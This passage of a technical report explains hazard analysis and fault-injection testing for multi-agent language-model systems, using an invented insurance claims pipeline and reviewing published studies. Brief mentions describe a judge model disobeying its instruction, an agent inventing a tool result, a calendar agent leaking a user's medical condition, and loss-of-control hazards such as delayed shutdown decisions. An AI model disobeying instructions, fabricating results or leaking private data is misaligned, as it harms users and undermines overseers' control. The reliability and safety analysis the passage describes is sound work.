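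The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which controllers give commands, called control actions, to which processes, and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an agent. Each acts on its own picture of the process, which may be out of date. A trained model makes this step harder. *RL-STPA* (2026) observes that the steps fit conventional engineered components neatly, but analysts have to reinterpret them when the controller is a trained neural network. A programmer can read an ordinary program's rule for approving a claim, but has to infer the decision agent's rule from its behaviour.

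In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could cause a hazard if the controller failed to give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied it for too long or too short a time. Last, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might do any of these things, or why a correct command might have no effect.

### Working through "approve payment"

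The payment service pays a claim when it receives the command "approve payment". The command comes automatically if the decision agent has accepted the claim and the classifier has given it a low score. Otherwise, it comes from a reviewer.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A valid claim is still in the reviewers' queue on the promised date | H2 |
| Given wrongly | Approval comes for a loss that the insurer has already paid | H1 |
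| Wrong time or order | Approval comes before the retrieval tool has fetched the current policy | H1 |
| Wrong duration | Approval for weekly hotel bills continues after the family has moved back home, or ends before they can | H1 or H2 |

A single payment has no duration, so an analyst in a hurry might skip the last row and never think of hotel bills.

The double payment in the second row could happen when a doubtful claim waits in the reviewers' queue and the customer, after ten days without news, writes again in slightly different words. The intake agent summarises the letter as a new claim, the decision agent accepts it, the classifier gives it a low score this time, and the payment service pays. The next day a reviewer approves the first copy, and the service pays again. Every component has met its specification, but the design gives the decision agent no feedback about claims still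 in the queue.

The team can turn this scenario into a test almost directly, using a copy of the system that moves no real money. The team puts a claim in the queue, sets the clock forward ten days, sends a reworded letter about the same loss, has a reviewer approve the first claim and counts the payments. The system passes if it pays once. The agents' wording varies from run to run, so the team should repeat the test with perhaps fifty different letters. It also needs to test for the opposite mistake, because a customer whose pipes burst twice in a month should receive two payments.

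### Failure modes and fault trees

Two older methods are more common in industry. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with the parts and works upwards. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe five steps: divide the system into components, state what each one does, list how each could fail with the cause and effect, score the risk, and choose countermeasures. The score is

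risk priority number = severity × probability × detectability

with each factor between 1 and 5. The third factor normally rises as a fault becomes harder to notice, although Sulaman and colleagues describe their scale the other way round. In their analysis of a car's collision avoidance system, a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 80. An attacker posing as a measuring device scored only 15, despite having the highest severity, because they rated it improbable.

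FMEA considers one cause at a time, so it would not reveal that the new claim form and the full queue are dangerous together. It also starts from a failure, and some problems occur without one. Leveson and Thomas give an example from car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, which blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. An analyst checking the car part by part would have found that the device worked.

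A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event down to the basic events that could cause it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, trace the method to work at Bell Laboratories on the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s. The analyst joins the possible causes with AND and OR, then finds the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of basic events that are enough to cause the unwanted one. Suppose the insurer pays a wrong sum if the intake agent misreads a date OR the database holds an old policy, AND the reviewer misses the error. The minimal cut sets are {misread date, missed error} and {old policy, missed error}. If the three probabilities are 1%, 0.5% and 10%, the chance of a wrong payment is about (1% + 0.5%) × 10%, or 0.15%.

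A fault tree can therefore handle combinations, but this arithmetic works only if the basic events are independent. For example, a storm that brings in hundreds of hurried letters would make both misreadings and missed errors more common that week. An analyst who knows about the link can add the storm to the tree as a common cause. Leveson and Thomas object more generally that such probabilities suit parts that fail at random, and that software and people don't fail that way.

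According to Leveson and Thomas, both methods also share component testing's assumption that parts behave the same alone as they do together, and they assume there are no feedback loops. The claims system has a feedback loop, so the second assumption does not hold for it.

### What the comparisons found

Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Two comparisons published before their handbook do not support a claim that strong.

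Sulaman and colleagues had one analyst apply FMEA and another apply STPA to the same collision avoidance system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. By the paper's count, 13 were common to both, 8 were found only by FMEA and 9 only by STPA. (Its table of matches leaves 11 for STPA alone, because two broad STPA hazards each cover two from FMEA.) Only STPA identified unnecessary braking, which comes up when the analyst asks about commands given wrongly. Only FMEA identified an attacker and a slow operating system, neither of which is a command in a control diagram. The FMEA analyst had 20 years' experience and the STPA analyst about five, so the study cannot show whether the differences came from the methods or the analysts.

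Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, with a different system for each method (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning). Of the safety requirements the groups wrote down, 44% came from STPA, 33% from FMEA and 23% from fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report these figures as recall, but they add up to 100%, so a requirement found with two methods seems to have counted twice. STPA covered 70% of the types of requirement, FMEA 60% and fault trees 30%. STPA took 116 minutes on average, FMEA 94 and fault trees 88. Per minute, STPA produced only about a tenth more requirements than FMEA.

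Giving analysts the design of a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident, tests a method better than counting requirements, because it shows whether the method would have caught the problem. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* list one such blind study by EPRI, an American electricity research institute, on a reactor's coolant injection system. Leveson and Thomas write that in some cases of this kind only STPA found the cause. They developed STPA, so replication by others would be stronger evidence.

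### What analysts fail to imagine

A dependency map contains only what somebody thought to put on it. STPA reduces this problem by requiring the analyst to consider four types of error for every control action on the diagram, but its questions don't cover actions missing from the diagram. In his slides *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas proposes a formal structure for scenarios in the last step, partly to help new analysts who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

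Having two people analyse the system separately also helps, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards both missed. If the two analyses in Sulaman's study were independent, the total number of hazards would be about 22 × 21 / 13, or 36. The analysts found 30 between them, so both missed about six. The true number is probably higher, since a hazard hard for one analyst to see is usually hard for the other.

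STPA can identify causes outside the software. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company. The analysis found technical, human and organisational causes that the sketch had not spelled out, including commercial pressure that delays a decision to shut the system down. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A later application, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), lists eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match what the deployed model can do. This could happen if a company upgrades the model without updating the safeguards.

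### Labour, and language models as analysts

The number of items to analyse grows quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions, four for each, and 320 loss scenarios, four for each of those. A team can reduce the work by following up only the hazards behind its most serious losses. Mylius cites a pilot at Google that needed only two engineers, working part-time for five months, to find defects. Doing the analysis first would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although that judgement was made in hindsight.

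A language model can also save labour by drafting the items. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the control diagram of an aircraft braking system from the handbook and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 wrong. Two earlier studies had found about half or fewer of such outputs correct. The judges accepted 49 of the 50 scenarios as useful, but they seem to have been generous, because 22 scenarios concerned hazards from other systems that the researchers had included in the prompt, such as a satellite that fails to collect data. The handbook may also have been in the model's training data. The study did not measure how many hazards the model left out.

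*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes the errors to expect. A model may cite a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Unless the tool around the model keeps records, nobody can trace an item back to the prompt and model version that produced it. The paper's tool rejects vague wording and checks cited standards against a list. It also creates a slot for each of the four types under every control action, and the model must either fill the slot or give a reason why it does not apply.

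The slots stop a model from skipping a type, but the model still draws the control structure. On three conventional systems, including a medical infusion pump, the models listed averages ranging from 45 unsafe control actions per system (GPT-4o) to 183 (Claude Sonnet 4). Since every control action gets four slots, the models must have differed in how many actions they put in the diagram or how many slots they dismissed. Newer models may be more thorough than these, which date from 2024 and 2025. For now it seems wise for people to draw the control structure and let a model fill in the slots.

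Repeating the analysis is also important, because a single run can mislead. In an early run, Tetteh and colleagues found that models raised all eight concerns they were looking for only when given the fullest set of written principles. The effect vanished when they held the settings that control randomness constant. Over three such runs, models raised an average of 4.7 of the eight concerns without any principles and 3.0 with the full set.

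### When agents choose their tools at run time

A map also goes out of date, and an agent that chooses its own tools can create a new path between two components during a run. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books a clinic appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. Each tool works as intended, but using them in sequence reveals the user's medical condition.

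Doshi and colleagues use an adapted form of STPA to derive rules about what information may flow where, rather than trying to list every sequence. In their example, the user values privacy, so the loss to prevent is a leak of private information. This leads to a requirement that notification emails contain only essential details, and then to an enforceable rule that no email may contain information private to someone other than its recipient. Software outside the agent would check every tool call and block it, allow it or ask the user to confirm it. Other rules would require a step, such as notifying everyone invited when a meeting moves.

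The rules can refer to labels on data and tools, such as "private" or "can write to outside systems". A rule about labels would also cover any tool added later, if it is labelled correctly. For instance, the insurer could rule that text from a customer's letter may not change the bank account on file unless a person confirms it. This rule would apply whichever tools the intake agent used.

Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in Alloy, a language for describing designs. Its analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a chosen length, and it quickly found a leak that no longer appeared once the rules were added. They checked only a model of the system and left the software that would enforce the rules to future work. The approach also depends on tools being labelled honestly, which is easier to ensure for a company's own tools than for tools from an open market. It suits agents with a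 narrow task, because nobody can state precise requirements for an agent that might do anything.

Rules of this kind limit the harm from an outdated map, but the team still has to maintain it. The insurer should review the language model's row whenever the supplier announces an update. It can also compare the matrix with traces of real runs and add any unmarked tool call. A trace won't reveal a dependency that hasn't yet affected a run, such as the routing software's limit of 200 features before the file grew. To find those dependencies, the team has to disturb a component on purpose and see what else changes.

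## How do deliberate faults reveal what depends on what?

A trace of one claim records that the retrieval tool sent the customer's policy to the decision agent, but not whether the policy affected the amount the agent set. The agent may have relied on the customer's letter alone. To find out, the team can rerun the claim with a different policy limit and see whether the amount changes. When the team's change is a fault, such as a missing page or a late reply, engineers call the technique fault injection.

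Traces are also a weak guide to the cause of a failure. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents a benchmark of 275 agent runs, with fault-free runs on the same inputs for comparison. The researchers injected ten types of fault and asked language models to name the type from the records with the labels removed. The best model was right 24.8% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. For some types of fault, the models did better when they could also see the fault-free run.

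### From hardware tests to chaos engineering

Researchers in dependable computing developed fault injection because many faults are too rare, dangerous or dependent on timing to wait for. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work such as Arlat and colleagues' in 1990, and to early tools that imitated hardware faults by altering the state of processors and memory. Netflix later pioneered chaos engineering (unrelated to chaos in mathematics), in which engineers inject controlled faults into a running online service to check that it can handle them.

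In 2015, Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein proposed lineage-driven fault injection, which helps engineers choose which faults to inject. It starts from a successful outcome and works back through the data that produced it to find the faults most likely to have prevented it. If a message could have arrived by either of two routes, the method breaks both, because with only one broken the message could still arrive by the other. Injecting the faults suggested by this analysis establishes whether the dependency matters. In *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025), Owotogbe proposed extending chaos engineering to groups of language-model agents, where hardly anyone had tried it.

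### Running one experiment on the claims system

*LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes a cycle of hypothesis, experiment, analysis and improvement. The hypothesis begins with the system's normal behaviour, or steady state, which engineers express as a measurable output and a threshold. A website's steady state could be that 95% of requests take less than half a second. For the claims system, it could be that at least 90% of a fixed set of test claims end with the correct decision and amount. The insurer needs test claims with known correct outcomes because the payment service pays wrong amounts as quickly as right ones, so response times would not reveal the errors.

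Next, before introducing a fault, the team writes down what it expects to happen, because people can explain almost any result afterwards. Suppose the policy reaches the decision agent without its page of exclusions. The team may predict that the agent will detect the missing page and mark the claim as doubtful, so that correct settlements stay at or above 90% while the reviewers' queue grows. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also recommends that teams state how much degradation they will accept and how quickly the system should recover, and that they run such experiments at least monthly.

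The team then injects the fault at one interface. A small program between the retrieval tool and the decision agent intercepts the policy, deletes the page and passes on the rest, so the team doesn't need to change either component. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes one such program, MCP-Injector, for agents that reach their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. One of its settings passes on every message unaltered. Clean runs should also go through the program, using this setting, so that any delay or bug it introduces affects both the clean and the faulty runs.

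The team also has to check that the fault took effect. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never took effect because the run ended before reaching the targeted message. Counting those runs as faulted would make the comparison less accurate.

After comparing faulted runs with clean ones, the team revises its dependency matrix. If incomplete policies lead to wrong amounts, the team keeps the mark between the retrieval tool and the decision agent and adds the measured effect. If nothing changes, the team should still keep the mark, because a different fault at the same interface might do harm. The team learns most when a fault affects a component it could not reach through the marked dependencies. For example, a delayed policy might make the decision agent repeat its requests to the language model. The intake agent could then slow down because both agents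 share the supplier's limit on requests per minute. The matrix has no mark showing that the decision agent can affect the intake agent, so the team would add one.

Language models can already do much of this work for ordinary software. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri built a system that proposes a hypothesis, runs the experiment and repairs the configuration. They planted a weakness in two web applications, one small and one large, and ran the system five times on each. It repaired the small application in all five runs, at an average cost of $0.21 per run, and the large one in four of the five, at an average of $0.84.

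### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose 90% of test claims succeed in clean runs and the team wants to be able to detect a fall to 80%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two success rates, and let n be the number of runs in each arm, meaning the set of runs under one condition. The difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n). To keep false alarms to 5% and detect a real fall 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true difference has to equal about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

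n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

The team therefore needs about 196 clean runs and 196 faulted ones. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 680 in each arm.

The team can often manage with fewer by using the same claims in both arms and comparing them pair by pair. If D is the share of pairs whose two results differ, and d is the fall in the success rate, the number of pairs needed is

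n = 7.84 × (D − d²) / d²

If the fault spoils one claim in ten and never rescues one, D is 0.10 and 71 pairs are enough.

That figure is based on the assumption that a claim which succeeds once without the fault would succeed every time. It might not, because language models choose their words partly at random. The blog post *Game Days for Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes how an agent that meets the same timeout may retry, switch to another tool or invent the result. Suppose every claim has a 90% chance of success in a clean run and an 80% chance in a faulted run, whether or not its twin succeeded. D is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, the formula gives 196 pairs, and pairing saves nothing. Most real systems probably lie between these extremes, because some claims are harder than others.

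Random output can also make a harmless fault look harmful. At a 90% success rate, about 9 claims in 100 would succeed in one run without the fault and fail in the next. A team that runs each claim once without the fault and once with it could blame the fault for those nine failures. It should first compare runs without the fault against each other. A fixed random seed, like the one MCP-Injector uses, makes the schedule of faults repeatable, but the agent may still respond to them differently each time.

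Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, injected a one-second delay into ChatDev, in which agents with different roles write software together, and ran 30 tasks five times under each condition. Delaying one call to the model lengthened the run by 48 seconds on average, and delaying one message between agents lengthened it by 59 seconds. The medians were only 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a minority of very slow runs must account for much of the average. The researchers attribute the extra time to the delay spreading through later steps. But the result is hard to interpret because ChatDev's running time probably varies a good deal anyway, and they do not report how much two sets of runs without the delay differ.

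Testing more interfaces takes more runs and raises the risk of false alarms. Testing one fault for each of the eleven marked cells in the insurer's matrix, with a shared clean arm, would take 12 × 196 = 2,352 runs. If none of the faults had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 43% (1 − 0.95¹¹). The team can apply a stricter threshold to each comparison, as Zhou and colleagues did, but it then needs more runs to keep the same power.

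### What happened when messages between agents failed

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published experiments totalling more than 29,000 runs. They used 100 tasks from five areas: online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. In each task, a worker agent gathered evidence, and other agents checked it and made a decision. The researchers tested three agent topologies with three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models of different sizes) and repeated every combination three times.

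The deliberate faults altered only messages, not the models or tools. In the main experiment, they either lost the request to the worker or interfered with the evidence that the worker passed on. The evidence could be missing, past its deadline, incomplete, changed in meaning, or replaced by an older message.

Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in task failure, though some of those tasks would have failed anyway. In another 1,457 runs, the fault had a recorded effect on what later agents did or believed, but the task still succeeded. A team that checked only the final result would miss these effects, but it would overestimate the harm if it stopped at the first visible effect.

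The researchers called a failure silent if the run continued after the fault, without being immediately rejected or stopped, and failed later. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives incomplete | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrives with a changed meaning | 26.3% |
| An older message replaces the evidence | 10.0% |
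| The request to the worker goes missing | 2.3% |
| Evidence goes missing or misses its deadline | 0% |

A missing message is easier to notice than one with three fields missing, which can still look ordinary. In the claims system, a claim would probably stop if the policy never arrived, but it might be paid if the policy arrived without its exclusions.

Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from the 76.2%. Only 8,335 failures, about two-thirds of the total, had complete records, and the rest may have been silent more or less often. In some tasks, the researchers also counted a run as a failure if the final result lacked specified evidence. The agents in one forum task gave the right answer but failed for this reason. An insurer's auditors might likewise object to a correct payment with no policy on file, but the customer would not notice anything wrong.

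The most harmful fault also varied by task. With the flat topology, evidence with a changed meaning led to failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but 3.1% of software repair runs. Incomplete evidence led to failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and every software repair run. An insurer therefore can't assume that the faults most dangerous to someone else's system are also the most dangerous to its own.

### Why the flat topology did better

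In the sequential topology, a planner instructed the worker, the worker sent its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reported to a decision agent. In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor instructed the worker, checked its evidence and made the decision. The flat topology kept the sequential chain but added a direct route from the worker to the decision agent. With deliberate faults, the flat topology succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential in 3.3% and the hierarchical in 3.2%.

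The difference comes almost entirely from the flat topology's extra, direct route to the verifier. The researchers' software altered the evidence on the main route, while the direct route carried a copy from before the alteration. When the evidence went missing on the main route, the flat topology's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than that of the other two topologies. When the fault occurred earlier, in the request to the worker or in the results from the worker's tools, the difference was below 0.7 points because both routes carried the same damage. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the evidence, which favoured the flat topology, and a mix with fewer such faults would have produced a smaller gap.

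The flat topology therefore has no general advantage, but an unaffected copy is valuable. In a follow-up experiment on protection, the flat topology failed all 18 runs in which the fault reached every route. The insurer could add a similar route by sending the policy directly to the reviewers as well as to the decision agent. The reviewers could then catch an exclusion that the agent never received, but not an out-of-date policy in the database, because they and the agent would receive the same version.

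Agents can also recover from a fault by using their tools again. In website administration with the sequential and hierarchical topologies, when the worker lost a tool's result, success rates were still between 35% and 76%, depending on the model. When the evidence was lost at the later handoff, no runs succeeded, because the worker had finished using its tools and could not look again. Traces of 110 runs with the DeepSeek model show how the worker recovered from the earlier loss. It later obtained another table of data in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

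Changing the model helped much less than changing the topology. Zhou and colleagues compared 1,408 cases run under every combination of model and topology. Moving to the flat topology fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures, while switching models fixed between 0.2% and 4.5%. A better model can reason better about the evidence it has but can't supply a missing policy. The three models tested do not include the strongest available, and a more capable one might more often notice that something is missing and ask for it.

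The extra route barely reduced silent failures, which fell from 17.6% of runs in the sequential topology to 16.6% in the flat one. Other failures became much rarer, so silent failures made up about half of all failures in the flat topology.

### Faults in tools, prompts and model replies

Other researchers have injected faults elsewhere in the system. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) alters tools' replies to agents. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) alters prompts, agents' outputs and the routing of messages. AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues) alters the model's replies on their way back from the supplier's servers.

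| Study | Comparable fault in the claims system | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta | The policy database limits the number of requests | Two agent designs on 20 office, travel, support and shopping tasks |
| Jia and colleagues | The intake agent's summary contains an invented fact | Three multi-agent systems, each on a different kind of task |
| AgentChaos | The supplier's server cuts off the decision agent's answer | Five agent systems with four models |

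Agents tend to cope better with a tool that is plainly broken than with one that returns bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports tests of five agent configurations, ten for each type of fault. The agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which its data were faulty. The AgentChaos project page describes a similar pattern for model replies. Agents usually detected server errors and timeouts and retried, but replies cut to 30% of their length passed as valid. These cuts did the most damage, and attempts to diagnose them from the output were right only 4.3% of the time.

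Gupta found the agents most vulnerable to limits on the number of requests. Of 80 runs under each condition, 93.75% succeeded with such limits and 98.75% succeeded when the only fault was a timeout, a difference of four runs. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take about 220 runs under each condition. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and one that reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, but chance could explain that gap too. The larger fall that Gupta reports, from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks, not from injecting faults.

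The studies agree that fixed pipelines are fragile, although the evidence is less consistent than some of the researchers suggest. On a set of programming problems, AgentChaos lowered the success rate of MapCoder, a pipeline, by 46 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The other three systems lost between 15 and 24 points. The project page states that the systems ranked in the same order with all four models, but its table shows that only MapCoder, in last place, kept the same rank. EvoMAC, which revises its solutions repeatedly, did best with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and third best with each of the other models.

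Jia and colleagues gave two systems a plan that could not work. The one with a judge and a correction loop still solved more than 89% of its tasks, while a programming pipeline solved 44% or 56%, depending on the model. The loop is a plausible explanation, since a judge can send bad work back. But the first system answered questions about tables and the second wrote programs, so the kind of task could account for part of the difference. The researchers also ran each task only once per condition and counted only tasks that had succeeded without a fault. As with the nine claims in a hundred, some of those tasks would have failed in a second run without a fault.

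Their most surprising result came when they told the judge to trust the other agent's work unconditionally, then put errors into that work. With GPT-5, the system still solved 6% of the tasks it had solved before. With the generally weaker DeepSeek-V3, it solved 71%, because that model often disobeyed the instruction and checked the work anyway. This is a poor reason to choose a less obedient model, which might also ignore a sound instruction. But the experiment showed that the loop's protection against errors relied on one sentence in the judge's prompt, a dependency that a diagram of the loop would not show.

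Some faults damage the task itself. For instance, Jia and colleagues replaced a request to sort data by revenue with one to organise it appropriately. Neither an agent nor a person could reliably recover the original request without asking the user what they meant. A low score after such a fault mainly shows that the system needs a way to ask questions.

In contrast, messages that the researchers duplicated, sent in circles or delivered to the wrong agents did little harm. The programming pipeline, the only one of the three systems in which they could inject these faults, kept solving more than 93% of its tasks. Ordinary code removed duplicates and filtered out irrelevant messages before the agents saw them. A team can test such code thoroughly and easily, so it makes sense to use it wherever a fixed rule is enough.

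### Replaying a recorded run

A team can remove some of the randomness from these comparisons by recording a run and replaying it. During the original run, software saves every model output and tool reply. In the replay, it supplies those saved outputs and replies up to a chosen step, so the agents reach that step with the same history. The team then changes one message and lets the agents continue live. Because the models' choices after that step are still random, the team repeats the continuation several times with the change and several times without it.

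Replay is particularly useful after a real failure. If the insurer paid a claim wrongly, the team can return to the point where the retrieval tool delivered the policy, supply the correct policy and see whether the payment comes out right. If it usually does, the payment depended on the policy. If the payment is still wrong, the team can try correcting the intake agent's summary. Seyedghorban and colleagues mention a related tool, AgenTracer, which combines replay with deliberate changes to single steps so that researchers know which step was decisive.

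But a recording contains only the replies to requests that the agents made the first time. If the decision agent receives a different policy, it might request the customer's previous claims, which the recording doesn't include. The team must then query a working copy of the database or simulate its reply, and the result may differ from what the real database would have returned that day. A recording made in quiet weeks also doesn't show how the reviewers behave when 300 claims are waiting.

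### Faults that nobody thinks to inject

Fault injection tests only the faults that somebody imagined or built into a tool. Another blog post, tianpan.co's *The Fault You Never Inject* (2026), argues that teams test agents against tools that fail but almost never against tools that promptly return a valid but wrong answer, such as an account balance three days out of date. The post cites no survey to support "almost never". If it is right, the results on faulty data suggest that the omission is serious.

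Teams need to foresee fewer causes of failure if they inject symptoms instead. Zhou and colleagues also disturbed the network underneath the agents and found that many causes produced the same few effects. Lost data, varying delays and broken connections could all reach an agent as a timeout, so a team that injects a timeout covers many causes without listing them. Similarly, doubling the size of each message between components would probably have exposed the limit behind the Cloudflare outage, even if nobody had thought about database permissions.

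This works less well for errors in meaning, because a summary can be wrong in too many ways to list, while only a few kinds of message delay matter. Jia and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, write plausible errors. These may not resemble the errors a particular intake agent makes, so the insurer should also collect real mistakes from past claims and inject those.

Most of these experiments also inject only one kind of fault per run, although AgentChaos tested some combinations and found them more damaging. A team that tested the insurer's new claim form and a full reviewers' queue separately could reasonably dismiss both and never see how many wrong payments they cause together.

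## How can tests reach combinations that nobody thought to try?

The new claim form and the full queue are one dangerous pair among many possible pairs. Ten conditions, each either present or absent, form 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete combinations. The insurer can't test them all, particularly because each combination needs many claims to reveal a change in the error rate. Its team needs a way to choose combinations that doesn't depend on someone already suspecting the right one.

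### Covering every pair in six runs

A failure that needs only two conditions will usually occur in any run that contains both, whatever the other conditions are. Combinatorial testing relies on this. As Lanus and Freeman (2025) explain in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, the team lists the factors, gives each one a few discrete values and chooses a strength t, the number of factors in each combination to be covered. It then generates a covering array, a set of runs in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. For ten two-valued factors and a strength of 2, six runs are enough. In the array below, 1 means that the condition is present.

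| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claim form | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full reviewers' queue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Updated language model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy database a day behind | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Handwritten letters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Newly retrained fraud classifier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
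| Policies with a missing page | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Letters in a second language | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow payment service | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims sent twice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every condition is absent in run 1 and present in three of the other five runs, and no two conditions have the same three. There are ten ways to choose three runs out of five, so this works for up to ten conditions. Any two conditions occur together in at least one run, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. Since their sets of three runs differ, there is also a run with only the first condition and a run with only the second. Both are absent in run 1. The number of runs grows slowly as conditions are added, and ten runs are enough to cover every pair among 126 conditions with the same construction.

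Each test run has to process a batch of claims. In the invented figures used earlier, the new form and the full queue together produce 37 wrong payments per thousand claims, compared with 4 when neither is present. A single claim would still have a 96% chance of being paid correctly, but in a batch of 200 the team could expect about seven wrong payments instead of about one.

The new form and the full queue occur together in runs 2 and 3. If those two batches go badly and the other four go well, the team knows something is wrong but not which conditions are responsible, because six pairs of settings occur in exactly those two runs, including the new form with the updated model. Lanus and Freeman suggest adding runs that separate these pairs, or using a larger array designed to locate faults. As far as they knew in May 2025, nobody had applied combinatorial fault location to AI-enabled systems.

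An array of strength 2 also misses many combinations of three or more conditions. No run above combines the new form, the full queue and claims sent twice. Ten conditions form 120 groups of three, each with eight possible settings, which makes 960 cases. Six runs can cover at most 720 of them.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Whether that matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause real failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that combinations of relatively few conditions triggered faults in a large distributed database system. The web page *Our Research Program*, from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn worked, reports a maximum of six variables across thousands of failure reports, with data from sources including medical devices, a web browser, a server and a NASA database. *Combinatorial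 Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example of a two-condition failure, which occurs only when the altitude setting is zero and the flow is less than 2.2 litres per minute.

If no failure needs more than six conditions, testing every combination of six is effectively as good as testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues limit this inference to variables with a small set of discrete values, and to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Language-model agents meet neither requirement well. A customer's letter can vary in endless ways, and what an agent does next depends on everything it has read and written so far. Richard and colleagues argue on similar grounds that agents weaken the basis of combinatorial tests, though they did not test this claim. Nobody appears to have validated the limit of six for systems of agents. Failure reports also contain only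 failures that somebody managed to diagnose, and a failure that needed eight conditions would be rarer and harder to diagnose.

For a classical component such as the fraud classifier, the team can apply the same idea to the training data and measure what share of the possible pairs of features it contains. Lanus and Freeman describe a model that was trained to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California and did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on the northern images did no worse on the southern ones. The northern images contained 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images contained of the northern pairs. The insurer could check in the same way whether its past claims include, for example, any from new customers with flooded holiday homes.

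### Measuring how conditions interact

A covering array can reveal a bad combination, but it usually has too few runs to measure how much each condition contributes. To measure that, the team needs a designed experiment, such as a full factorial design, which tests every combination of the chosen conditions. The new form and the queue make four combinations, and their results in the earlier example give an interaction term of 37 − 5 − 6 + 4 = 30.

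With more conditions, the team uses regression, which finds the set of effects that best fits all the results. A model of ten conditions has 56 unknowns: a constant, ten separate effects and 45 pair interactions. Estimating them takes at least 56 different runs, and including three-way interactions would take more.

Teams often run fewer tests by using a fractional factorial design, which covers a balanced selection of the combinations, but this has a drawback. Suppose the insurer adds handwritten letters as a third condition, they have no effect, and the team tests four of the eight combinations.

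| New form | Full queue | Handwritten letters | Wrong payments per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
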